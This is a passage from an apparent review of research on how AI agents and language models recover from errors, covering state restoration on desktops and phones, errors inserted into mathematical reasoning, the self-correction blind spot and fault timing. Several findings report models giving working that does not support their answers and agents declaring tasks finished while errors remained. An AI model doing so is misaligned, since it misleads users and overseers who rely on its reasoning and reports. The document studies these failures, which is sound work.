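Bu and colleagues found a larger effect on their shorter tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B several times, each time on 100,000 examples. When all the examples were human demonstrations without corrections, the model completed 10.4 percent of the tasks in GUI-RobustEval. When they replaced 10,000 of these with examples of people correcting their own mistakes, success rose to 11.5 percent. When they instead used 10,000 examples of recovery from agents' mistakes, success rose to 19.5 percent. People's corrections may have helped less because people tend to make different mistakes from agents, such as typing errors.

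The model completed 21.4 percent of ordinary OSWorld tasks when recovery examples made up a tenth of its training data, but only 14.8 percent when they made up three tenths. Bu and colleagues attribute the decline to ineffective reflection. They used 800,000 examples to train a larger model, RoTS-32B, which completed 33.2 percent of tasks five steps after a mistake, about the same as Qwen3-VL-Plus. The researchers all work for Alibaba Cloud, which developed both RoTS and the Qwen-VL models.

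### Restoring an earlier state

An agent can also recover by undoing the damage and returning the machine to an earlier state. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces RETRACE, a test of this ability. Here, the experimenters caused the errors themselves. They took a run in which an agent had completed a task, returned the machine to a point partway through, and prompted the same model to go off track. The model usually took one wrong action, or five in a longer version of the test.

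A machine's state has a visible part, the screen, and a hidden part, such as files and settings. RETRACE tests both. Let a₁, a₂, …, aₙ be the actions that originally completed the task from the earlier state. The agent has restored that state if two conditions hold:

1. The new screenshot is almost identical to the original one, with a score of at least 0.99 on a standard measure of image similarity.
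2. Replaying a₁, a₂, …, aₙ from the restored state completes the task again.

Bang and colleagues used only runs whose actions had completed the task in three consecutive replays. If a replay fails, the cause is therefore probably a difference in the restored state rather than chance.

Suppose an agent has typed a letter and has to save it in the Documents folder. It only needs to press the keys for saving, type the name "letter", and press Enter, because a configuration file makes Documents the default folder. But the agent mistakenly changes the default to Downloads, then tries to recover by closing the settings window. The screen now looks exactly as it did before.

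The screenshots match, so the first condition holds. But the same three actions now save the letter in Downloads. The program that checks the task finds no letter in Documents, so the restoration fails. To pass, the agent has to both close the window and change the default folder back.

The second condition reveals only hidden changes that affect the current task, so an agent that had also changed the default printer could leave that setting wrong and still pass. The test can also be too strict, because a replayed click may miss a button that has moved slightly, while a working agent would find it. RETRACE counts a case as a failure if only one of the two conditions holds. When Bang and colleagues compared these verdicts with human judgments, the annotators agreed 81.2 percent of the time.

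### How often agents restored the state

In the first version of the test, agents received no instruction to restore anything and continued from the error. The table shows the share of states they restored on OSWorld, averaged over three samples of test cases.

| Agent | Up to 2 steps | Up to 4 steps | Up to 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 13.3% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.2% |
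| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

For the top three agents, the rate fell when they had more steps, probably because they carried on with the task and moved further from the earlier state. An agent that fixes the mistake and then makes progress fails this test, even though the user would be satisfied. The low rates therefore show that agents seldom return to an earlier state without being told to, which doesn't mean they seldom recover.

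In the second version, the agent received a screenshot of the earlier state and an instruction to return to it. This raised the restoration rate by about 18 percentage points on average across OSWorld and a similar benchmark for Windows. The gain varied by model. With the instruction and a summary of the earlier state, UI-TARS-1.5-7B undid a single wrong action in 27 to 32 percent of cases, depending on its settings. EvoCUA-32B did so in 0 to 4 percent, although it completes about three times as many ordinary OSWorld tasks. Bang and colleagues suggest that EvoCUA-32B's training, which consisted largely of runs that went straight to a goal, may have weakened its ability to return to an earlier state.

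### When attempts at recovery do harm

Bang and colleagues took 83 tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed and restored the machine to a chosen step themselves by replaying the agent's actions. The agent then tried again, up to five times. It solved more tasks when it resumed from a later step than when it started over, and the advantage was largest when it had few attempts.

The benefit was much less certain when agents had to restore an earlier state themselves. In complete runs on OSWorld, a separate model checked for mistakes. When it detected one, the agent had up to ten steps to restore an earlier state before resuming the task. The table compares task completion with and without this procedure, averaged over two runs of the benchmark.

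| Agent | Without restoration | With restoration | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% | +2.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% | −1.5 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% | −3.3 |

The changes are small compared with the variation between runs, which was up to four percentage points either way, so none is conclusive. But EvoCUA-32B, which was worst at restoring earlier states, also had the largest loss.

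The procedure can do harm when it fails to restore the environment. The scaffold still tells the agent that the environment has been restored, and it removes the later steps from the agent's history, which might have exposed the problem. In one run, the agent had to change a document's font to Times New Roman. After a failed restoration, a terminal window covered the screen and the list of fonts was no longer visible. The agent scrolled down to look for Times New Roman as if the list were still open.

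## How often do models recover from errors inserted into mathematical reasoning?

GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B reached the right answer to school-level word problems in 49 to 76 percent of cases after researchers raised one number in the models' working by 1. When researchers raised the number by 101, the models reached the right answer in 89 to 97 percent of cases. Models recover much less often when the inserted text carries the error through to a wrong answer, or when the problem is hard for them.

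The model has no tools in these tests. It gets only a question and part of a written solution, so it has to find the error by checking the solution against the question and what it learned in training.

### How the test works

The experimenter usually takes a correct solution written by the model, changes one number or step, and deletes everything after the change. The model then continues as though it had written the altered text itself, and the experimenter checks the final answer. The original solution serves as the clean run.

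Suppose a school buys 5 boxes of 12 pens, gives 18 pens to teachers and shares the rest equally among 6 classes. A correct solution has three lines:

1. 5 × 12 = 60 pens in total
2. 60 − 18 = 42 pens for the classes
3. 42 ÷ 6 = 7 pens per class

The experimenter changes the first line to 5 × 12 = 66 and deletes the other two. The model might then do one of three things:

- It points out that 5 × 12 is 60, redoes the working and answers 7. This is a visible correction.
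- It writes 66 − 18 = 48 and 48 ÷ 6 = 8. Both calculations are right, but the error remains and the answer is wrong.
- It writes 66 − 18 = 42 and 42 ÷ 6 = 7. The answer is right, but the model never mentions the error, and its second line is false.

A test that checks only the final answer gives silent recovery and visible correction the same score. That is fair to a user who only needs the number, but after a silent recovery, anyone who reads the working to check the answer would find that the working doesn't support it.

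### From changed answers to recovery

Inserting errors into reasoning grew out of research into whether a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering, determines the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had one language model rewrite a sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and a 175-billion-parameter model then continued from there. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and counted how often the final answer changed. The answer changed roughly 52 percent of the time on algebra problems and 7 percent on easy science questions, averaged over different positions for the mistake.

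Lanham and colleagues compared each new answer with the model's original answer, whether or not that was correct, so these figures are not recovery rates. The model originally solved only 43 percent of the algebra problems, so an unchanged answer could be wrong both times. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models often relied less on their written reasoning, but they measured this by comparing answers with and without reasoning, not by inserting mistakes.

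Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, measured recovery directly by changing one number in each of a set of correct solutions to mathematical word problems from four datasets. They checked by hand that the original reasoning was valid and that following the altered number would lead to a wrong answer. They also read every response to see how the model recovered. The table pools their results across the four datasets, with 959 to 1,086 responses for each model and size of error.

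| Model | Recovered, error of 1 | Recovered visibly, error of 1 | Recovered, error of 101 | Recovered visibly, error of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.1% | 55.6% | 97.2% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 64.2% | 3.1% | 89.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.6% | 4.4% | 89.0% | 16.2% |

Percentages are shares of all responses. Yee and colleagues counted a recovery as visible if the model named the error, redid the calculation or immediately gave the correct value. GPT-4 usually did one of these, while Claude 3 Opus almost always reached the right answer without any sign of a correction in the text.

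The location of the error mattered as much as its size. In another experiment, GPT-4 recovered from 97 percent of errors in numbers that had already appeared correctly, such as writing 6 boxes when the question says 5. It recovered from 77 percent of errors in newly calculated numbers, like the 66 in the pen example. When the wrong number appeared a second time before the model took over, recovery fell to 41 percent. A model can fix a copying error by looking back at the question, but repeating a wrong number makes it look more credible.

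Random typing errors made Claude 3 Opus more likely to recover. When Yee and colleagues replaced ten letters or other non-numerical characters in the text before the wrong number, its recovery rate rose from 62–70 percent to 98.5–100 percent, depending on the problem set. They think the typing errors led the model to expect other mistakes. Nearly all of these recoveries were silent, though, so the model's text gives no direct evidence for this.

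### Whole passages of unhelpful reasoning

Later researchers applied the method to reasoning models and inserted much longer passages. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed four kinds of text at the start of a model's reasoning:

- rambling that contains no information about the problem
- irrelevant reasoning about a different question, such as one on photosynthesis in the middle of a polynomial problem
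- misdirecting reasoning about a slightly altered question, such as finding p(6) when the question asks for p(8)
- incorrect reasoning about the right question, written by a small model that had got the answer wrong

They mainly tested five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger reasoning model R1. The 2,064 questions came from five datasets, two in mathematics and the others in science and coding. They tested incorrect reasoning only on the 1,240 questions that the small model got wrong at least once in five attempts.

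Without inserted text, every model averaged more than 70 percent across the datasets. All four kinds of inserted text lowered that score. Yang and colleagues show most of the losses only in plots, but they say which were most severe. They also measured how much accuracy rose when they added the sentence "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted text.

| Inserted reasoning | Loss of accuracy | Gain from the added sentence |
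|---|---|---|
| Rambling | Smaller | 2–13 points |
| Irrelevant, first 10% or in full | Severe | 2–13 points |
| Misdirecting, first 10% | Smaller | 2–13 points |
| Misdirecting, in full | Severe | 15–34 points |
| Incorrect | Severe | 15–34 points |

In the worst case, a model kept 8 percent of its original accuracy. Even with the added sentence, the models reached at most about half of their original accuracy after incorrect or full misdirecting reasoning.

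The larger models recognised irrelevant reasoning almost perfectly when asked directly, but often followed it when it appeared in their own reasoning. The models that repeated a broken calculator's output showed a similar gap between judging an error and acting on it. However, the models were poor at recognising incorrect reasoning even when asked.

Larger models did worse with short irrelevant passages. When Yang and colleagues inserted only the first 10 percent of an irrelevant thought, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. They also found that larger models did no better, and often did worse, in two other model families and in a test where the inserted text contained a harmful request. Size made little difference when they inserted the complete irrelevant thought.

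The researchers also read 30 successful and 30 failed attempts by the 70-billion-parameter model after a short irrelevant passage was inserted. In 28 of the failures, the model continued with the irrelevant topic. In 29 of the failures, it stopped at least once to reconsider, but checked only details within the wrong line of reasoning. Phrases such as "let me check that again" are therefore weak evidence that a model has noticed the real problem.

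### The same error in the model's output or the user's message

A model that fails to correct an error may not know the right answer, or it may know and still carry on. To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same wrong solution in two places. In one version, it appeared as the beginning of the model's own response. In the other, it appeared in the user's message, and the model wrote a new response. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as:

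**blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's output ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)**

Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer in 65.2 percent of grade-school word problems when the error was in the user's message and in 1.9 percent when it was in the model's own output, so its blind spot was 1 − 1.9 ÷ 65.2, or 97.1 percent. The blind spot is set to zero if a model never reaches the right answer when the error is in the user's message.

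The mean for 14 models without reasoning training or with reasoning switched off was 64.5 percent. On average, a model was only about a third as likely to reach the right answer when the error was in its own output as when it was in a user message. The percentage measures that relative drop, not a failure rate, and its baseline is the user-message version instead of a clean run.

The next table gives the mean accuracy of the 14 models. The middle column gives their accuracy when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's output.

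| Problems | Error in model's output | The same, followed by "Wait" | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| 1,313 grade-school word problems | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| 448 harder problems with real model errors | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

Models varied widely around these averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6 percent of the errors in its own output, while Qwen3-14B with reasoning switched off corrected one of 286 (0.4 percent).

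Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though usually less. Every solution in the test contained an error, so it did not measure how often these cues would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some were negative, meaning the model did better when the error was in its own output. The table compares models' accuracy when the error was in their own output, averaged over the three problem sets. The last column gives the result for the same model with reasoning switched on or for a related reasoning model.

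| Model without reasoning | No cue | With "Wait" | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.4% | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

Adding one word closed most of the gap, which means many of these models could already correct the errors but did not start doing so. Yang and colleagues added a similar sentence, but it was much less effective, perhaps because their models already wrote extended reasoning and had to abandon a longer line of thought.

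### Possible explanations for the blind spot

Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to training data. In five common collections of examples for training ordinary chat models, the median example contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections, its blind spot shrank by 76.0 percent. On the trivial questions, accuracy with the error in its own output rose from 13.6 to 61.9 percent. Accuracy with the error in the user's message fell from 79.7 to 67.8 percent, which accounts for part of the reduction in the blind spot on those questions.

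In a second experiment, Tsui measured how the model's internal activity differed between an error in its own output and the same error in a user's message, then shifted the activity towards the user-message state. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on grade-school problems from 1.9 to 25.8 percent. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activity in that direction, so the cue seems to work in another way.

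The comparison changes both who appears to have written the error and whether the model must respond. If the wrong answer ends the model's own output, the model can stop there, but a user's message requires a reply. Tsui acknowledges that the test cannot separate these two differences, so some of the blind spot may come from models treating the answer as complete.

Inserted errors may also be easier to correct than a model's own. Tsui collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own errors in a user message. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. They may not have known how to correct the rest, so the 64.5 percent figure does not indicate how many of its own errors a model could fix with better prompting.

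Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, argue that the blind spot occurs when an error grows as it passes through the model's successive steps, meaning that a growth measure ρ is at least 1. They predict that a cue should work if its strength exceeds (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ). But when ρ is at least 1, that threshold is zero or negative, so almost any cue should work, however weak. The formula therefore cannot explain why "Wait" helps more than "However". The proof also derives the condition with the inequality reversed, so it does not support the stated result.

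### Harder problems

The effect of an inserted error also depends on how hard the task is for the model. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in a model's correct solutions, removed the steps after it and let the model continue. They placed the error a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B, from 21,238 continuations. The second column shows the model's accuracy on each question set before they selected the correct solutions.

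| Question set | Ordinary accuracy | Right answer, error ignored | Right answer, visible correction | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model can often answer an easy problem from the question alone, but it needs its written steps to solve a hard one, so it is more likely to follow a wrong step there. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. In a small reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, inserted errors led to wrong answers less often, and problem difficulty had less effect.

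The results in the table are not directly comparable, because Jia and Mu altered numbers or operations in the mathematics problems but used misleading statements in the other two sets. They therefore also tested the missing combinations of error type and problem set. Misleading statements in grade-school mathematics led to wrong answers in 6.5 percent of cases, while altered numbers in hard multistep arithmetic did so in 64.5 percent. In their statistical analysis, difficulty accounts for 98.8 percent of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8 percent.

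That probably understates how much the kind of error matters on hard problems. Misleading statements led to wrong answers in only 18.6 to 24.2 percent of cases across three computational tasks, including the same multistep arithmetic. A false statement about the answer may be easier to ignore than a wrong number that the next calculation uses.

The split between ignored and visibly corrected errors is unreliable. The judge model labelled between 4.0 and 89.2 percent of right answers as ignoring the error, depending on which of four sets of instructions Jia and Mu gave it. The number of wrong answers caused by the error is much more reliable. Two people labelled 500 continuations and agreed every time on whether the error had caused a wrong answer.

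Models appear more likely to recover from an error if they take over before later steps have used it. Gemma recovered 96 percent of the time on grade-school mathematics when Jia and Mu ended the inserted text right after the altered step and left the model to finish the problem. Self-Correction Bench uses problems from the same source, but its average recovery was 18.3 percent. For that test, Tsui had a language model rewrite the solution so that the mistake led to a wrong answer. The two tests used different models, which could explain some of the gap, but GPT-4 also recovered less often when a wrong number appeared twice.

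### What agent runs add

In both reasoning tests and agent runs, the error stays in the prompt and the model may build on it. Jia and Mu suggest that their test can represent cases where a false tool result, a retrieved document or another agent's work enters a model's reasoning. Among agent faults, silent faults are the most similar to these inserted errors.

The main difference between mathematical reasoning and agent tasks is feedback. If a model continues from the incorrect figure of 66 pens, nothing outside its own reasoning will contradict it. An agent that orders the pens might receive a delivery note for 60. Such feedback can reveal an error that the model would never have found by rereading its work, as when Git's output showed that a coding agent had been building a website outside the repository. Feedback can also arrive too late, or reinforce the error when tests pass because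 they do not cover what is missing.

Reasoning tests also do not measure whether an agent can undo its earlier actions. In the pen problem, the model only has to write a different number, but an agent may also have to reverse what it has already done, as with the miscounted trophies.

Finally, the errors an agent encounters may be in tool results, files or another agent's work instead of its current response. Tsui suggests that passing one agent's output to another might reduce the blind spot, because the second agent would receive the errors as input. The coding agents that inherited wrong patches received errors in roughly this way, yet most left the faults in place. Perhaps models treat a wrong solution in a user's message as something to comment on, whereas those agents had a task to finish and no warning that the existing code was wrong.

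## Does it matter when in a run the fault arrives?

Timing affects recovery, but results differ on whether early or late faults do more harm. An early error leaves the agent more steps to notice it, but more of the later work may depend on it. On Android phones, agents' own mistakes lowered success by 8.8 percentage points when they came early and by 3.4 points when they came late. In tests of scientific reasoning, late faults reduced accuracy more than early ones.

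### Four meanings of depth

The depth of a fault can mean four different things. Suppose an agent plans a business trip in 20 steps. At step 4 it writes down the wrong arrival date, and by step 14 it has used that date to book a hotel, a car and a dinner. At that point:

- the step number of the error is 4
- the run was 20 percent complete when the error occurred
- ten steps have passed since the error
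- three bookings depend on it

An error's position in the task, its age, and the amount of later work that depends on it can vary separately. An error at step 4 would come halfway through an eight-step task, but earlier in a longer one. If the agent spent the ten steps after an error reading restaurant reviews instead of making bookings, the error would be just as old, but no booking would depend on it. The desktop tests in which agents took over up to 25 steps after a mistake varied the mistake's age, but not the point in the task at which it arose.

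### A toy calculation

In a made-up example, a task takes 12 steps, and an agent that has made an error has a 10 percent chance of noticing it at each later step. An error at step 2 leaves ten steps, so the agent has a 65 percent chance of noticing it (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An error at step 10 leaves only two steps, and the chance falls to 19 percent (1 − 0.9²).

The agent also needs enough steps to repair the error. If every step after the early error builds on it, the agent has to redo the wrong step, and undo and redo each later one, so an error it notices *k* steps later takes 1 + 2*k* extra steps to repair. Nothing depends on the late error, so repairing it takes one extra step. The table shows how often the agent repairs each error in time, by the number of steps allowed beyond the 12 the task needs.

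| Spare steps | Early error repaired | Late error repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 19% |
| 3 | 10% | 19% |
| 5 | 19% | 19% |
| 11 | 41% | 19% |
| 21 | 65% | 19% |

When the agent has fewer than five spare steps, it repairs the late error more often than the early one, even though it notices the early one more than three times as often.

Real agents probably don't have a constant chance of noticing an error. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,403 errors that agents made without any injection in computer-use and web tasks. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52 percent), often within a few steps. This suggests that recovery is most likely soon after the error, perhaps because agents fix the easy errors first. If so, the eight extra steps after an early error add less to the chance of recovery than in the example. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent showed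 no sign of having recognised the error, so recovery doesn't always depend on noticing.

Extra steps help only if they bring new information or the agent rechecks what it already has. As *SSCBench* (2026) points out, later tool calls may expose an injected error before it influences the run, only afterwards, or never. For example, an agent with the wrong arrival date can't discover the error from a hotel confirmation that repeats the date, but it might from an email sent by the person it is due to meet.

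### Experiments that move the fault

Few experimenters have injected the same kind of fault at several points in a run and reported the results for each. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) reports results for disturbances inserted early, midway and late in multi-turn scientific conversations. For three kinds of disturbance, the average loss of accuracy across models was larger with late insertion than with early, rising from about 3.4 to 9.6 percent for one kind, from 3.7 to 10.9 percent for another, and from 30.6 to 37.3 percent for the most harmful. These increases of 6 to 7 percentage points are much smaller than the difference between the mildest kind and the most harmful.

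*Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) reports a steeper rise in the harm from later faults in grade-school mathematics, where the model has no tools. A wrong number lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 14.64 percent at step 2 and by 51.69 percent at the last of four steps. Reversing an arithmetic operator instead caused a loss of up to 56.78 percent, at the last of three steps. The paper attributes this to the model becoming more committed to its line of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the last step usually produces the answer, so the model has almost nothing left to write in which it could correct the fault.

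In most other fault studies, the timing of the fault changes along with something else. ToolMaze attaches each fault to a specific tool, so the step at which it occurs depends on the task. In the runs that Kraishan studied, timeouts and false values arrived at a median step of 2, while missing tools and renamed inputs arrived at a median step of 5, so some of the differences between those faults could come from timing.

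Random faults also make it hard to separate the effect of timing from that of task length. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), each eligible tool step has a fixed chance of a fault, so a longer task is more likely to contain at least one. A fault at step 10 can occur only in a task that lasts that long, and such tasks are often harder in other ways. A fair test would inject the same fault into the same task at several steps and repeat each version. It would also have to control the number of steps left after the fault, because a fixed total limit gives the agent fewer steps to recover from a late one.

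### Early and late mistakes on a phone

The most detailed comparison of timing in agents uses mistakes the agents made themselves. In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) collected 312 episodes from 21 models working on 104 phone tasks. A language model located the first mistake in each episode, and 90.8 percent of the steps it marked matched human labels. Software then restored the phone and the history to their state at a chosen point, and another agent usually took over.

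In some runs the new agent started just before the mistake, and in others just after it. The gain from starting before the mistake is the value of rewinding. In a further test, the agent started after the mistake and one supplied action, which was the first step of an attempt that either later recovered or failed. The difference in success between the two is the value of a correct action. Lim and colleagues call supplying the action "injection", but here it means giving help rather than causing a fault.

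The table shows both gains in percentage points of task success, averaged over 18 models.

| Steps before the mistake | Episodes | Gain from rewinding | Gain from a correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 116 | +8.76 | −1.01 |
| 4 to 6 | 100 | +7.67 | +7.55 |
| 7 or more | 96 | +3.41 | +5.86 |

Rewinding helped most after early mistakes, while a correct action helped only after later ones. From the earliest group to the latest, the correct action gained 12.22 points relative to rewinding, with a 95 percent interval of 4.1 to 20.8. The shift went the same way in 17 of the 18 models. Lim and colleagues also found it when they analysed short, medium and long runs separately, so task length alone does not explain it. However, a correct action beat rewinding by only 2.44 points in the latest group, a small difference for 96 episodes.

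Rewinding removes the mistake, so the benefit of rewinding also measures how much harm the mistake did. By that measure, early mistakes did more harm than late ones, the opposite of the pattern in the reasoning tests. Lim and colleagues suggest that a second attempt works well after an early mistake because little has happened yet, while after a late mistake the agent has a long history and mainly needs the right next action. It is also possible that late mistakes do less damage because less work remains, or that the agents often fail late in difficult tasks even without the mistake. The agents' own behaviour determined when each mistake occurred, so early and late mistakes may also be different kinds of mistake.

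An agent that starts just before the mistake still inherits another agent's history. GUI-Owl-7B, a model trained to operate interfaces, completed 56.7 percent of the 104 tasks from scratch. It succeeded in 40.4 percent of the 312 episodes when it started just before the mistake and 27.2 percent when it started just after. Taking over a correct but unfamiliar run therefore seems to have lowered this model's success rate about as much as the mistake did. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the three rates were 61.5, 62.2 and 58.3 percent.

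The gains from a correct action may also not reflect the hardest failures. In a smaller, human-checked set, 13 of 65 replayed cases had no successful recovery to take an action from, so Lim and colleagues could not include them in the comparison.

### When failed runs go wrong

Errors that lead to failure often occur early in a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, using a language model to identify the earliest error that contributed to each failure. In the 88 runs from one collection, that error came a median of 18 percent of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the failure was 67 percent of the run's length.

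These figures don't show that early errors are more dangerous. The sample contains no successful runs, so we can't tell from it how many early errors the agents repaired. Looking for the earliest contributing error also favours early steps. The labels are uncertain too, although 59 percent fell within one step of the point that human annotators marked as decisive.

More time often did not help, because the agents ignored the evidence they had. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained information contradicting the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only 7. In 32 of the 68, that information was already there when the error occurred. The annotating model judged that restoring the agents' own state to before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56, the problem lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agents would probably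 have repeated the error.

Restarting a failed run from each step in turn gives a more direct measure of when it becomes hard to save. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) applies this method to coding agents. In one run, an agent investigating a spacing bug in the plotting library matplotlib succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts when restarted from step 5. At step 6, it decided that the relevant code was in a different part of the library, and it succeeded in none of 32 attempts when restarted from there. The true success rate after step 6 could still be as high as about 9 percent, but the drop is large, and it came 11 steps before the agent stated its wrong diagnosis in full.

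Another coding run failed gradually. The agent succeeded in 6 of 8 attempts from step 5 and in 20 of 32 from step 7, where it formed a wrong idea about the cause of the bug. Its chances then fell until it reached the point of no return at step 28. This kind of mistake can ruin a run in a single step, but here the agent could still recover for twenty steps.

### Errors in the history and in the environment

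As a run goes on, an error can leave traces in both the agent's history and its environment. In the phone tests, rewinding restored both. Many scaffolds edit only the history, for example by summarising a long run or removing failed steps. One reason to remove failed steps is self-conditioning, the tendency of models to make more errors once their context contains earlier ones. But removing those steps from the history doesn't undo their effects on the environment.

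Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, separated the effect of an agent's history from the effect of the grid it was working on. In their first experiment, agents looked up hidden values and entered them in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. They took 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value and stopped each run two thirds of the way through. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from the same grid, with one of four versions of the history. The recovery rate is the share of the next two or three entries needing work, usually including the wrong one, that were correct at the end.

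| History given to the agent | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Original | 50.1% |
| Original with an uninformative note | 50.6% |
| Original with a note giving the mistake and the correct value | 65.8% |
| Altered to show the agent entering the correct value | 43.7% |

Each rate comes from 638 runs, all of which started with the wrong value still in the grid. Both the truthful note and the altered history showed the agent the correct value, but the altered history also implied that the entry was already right. Agents did worse with the altered history than with a history that showed the mistake.

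Most of the gain from the truthful note came from the entry whose answer it supplied, and a scaffold may not have the correct value. The agents also had only 24 steps, and 71.4 percent of the runs used all of them, so the limit may have affected the size of the differences. The limit did not cause the differences, because the contrast between the two edits was even larger after six steps.

In the second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues changed the environment as well. They stopped runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications, just after a change to a database. They then kept or reversed the change, and told the agent that the change had succeeded or failed. The table gives the share of whole tasks that the same two models completed, with 260 runs in each cell.

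| State of the database | Told that the change succeeded | Told that it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Change absent | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| Change present | 48.8% | 38.5% |

Agents did better when the message matched the database. They scored 17 points lower after a false report of success than after a true report of failure, and 10 points lower after a false report of failure than after a true report of success. A false failure message can also lead to duplicates. In tasks where the change added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51 percent of runs after a false failure message and in 4 percent after a true success message. The failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed, which may have strengthened its effect.

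Agents also produce such mismatches on their own. In the source runs for the grid tasks, agents declared 1,074 runs finished, and 393 of those still held a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as entered.

### Actions that cannot be undone

How much an old error costs depends on what the agent has done since. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide actions into four classes by what it takes to undo them:

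- Reading a file or searching a database changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo.
- Creating a file is fully reversible, because the agent can delete it.
- Sending an email or booking a ticket allows only compensation, such as a correction or a cancellation with a fee.
- A settled payment, or the deletion of data with no backup, is irreversible.

Suppose the agent planning the business trip notices the wrong date after twelve steps of searching and drafting. It can correct its notes and carry on. If it instead notices one step after paying for a non-refundable hotel room, it can still book the right night, but it can't get the money back. The older error is easier to repair here because the agent hasn't taken any irreversible action based on it.

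Zhai and colleagues also tested timing, but they used a mock model and changed the user's instructions partway through instead of injecting a fault. Under their repair method, the average number of wasted actions rose from zero when the change came before any hard-to-undo action to 2.10 when it came after all of them. These results describe the repair method's behavior and don't measure how well language models recover. They recommend postponing irreversible steps, which would also give an agent more time to find an earlier error before its effects become permanent.

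## Has training for reasoning or on faults improved recovery?

Training on faults has improved recovery by a few percentage points in one study and by more than 60 in another, although part of the larger gain came from a lookup table that the agent uses while it runs. The evidence on reasoning is mixed. Reasoning models are less likely to add new mistakes to old ones, and agents make up fewer answers when they write out their reasoning, but neither effect has clearly led agents to recover from more faults.

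### How old errors lead to new ones

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a long task made of very easy steps. The prompt lists 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

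To test whether earlier mistakes were causing later ones, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with histories in which a chosen share of the answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, larger models did better, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even in those three models. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a language model learns to produce a likely continuation of its prompt, and that the likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. Larger models are better at predicting continuations, so size does not protect against this self-conditioning.

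The accuracy of Qwen3 models with thinking switched on stayed stable at turn 100, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. The software also removes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model works through each turn afresh. Ordinary models asked to write out their steps still became less accurate as the errors increased.

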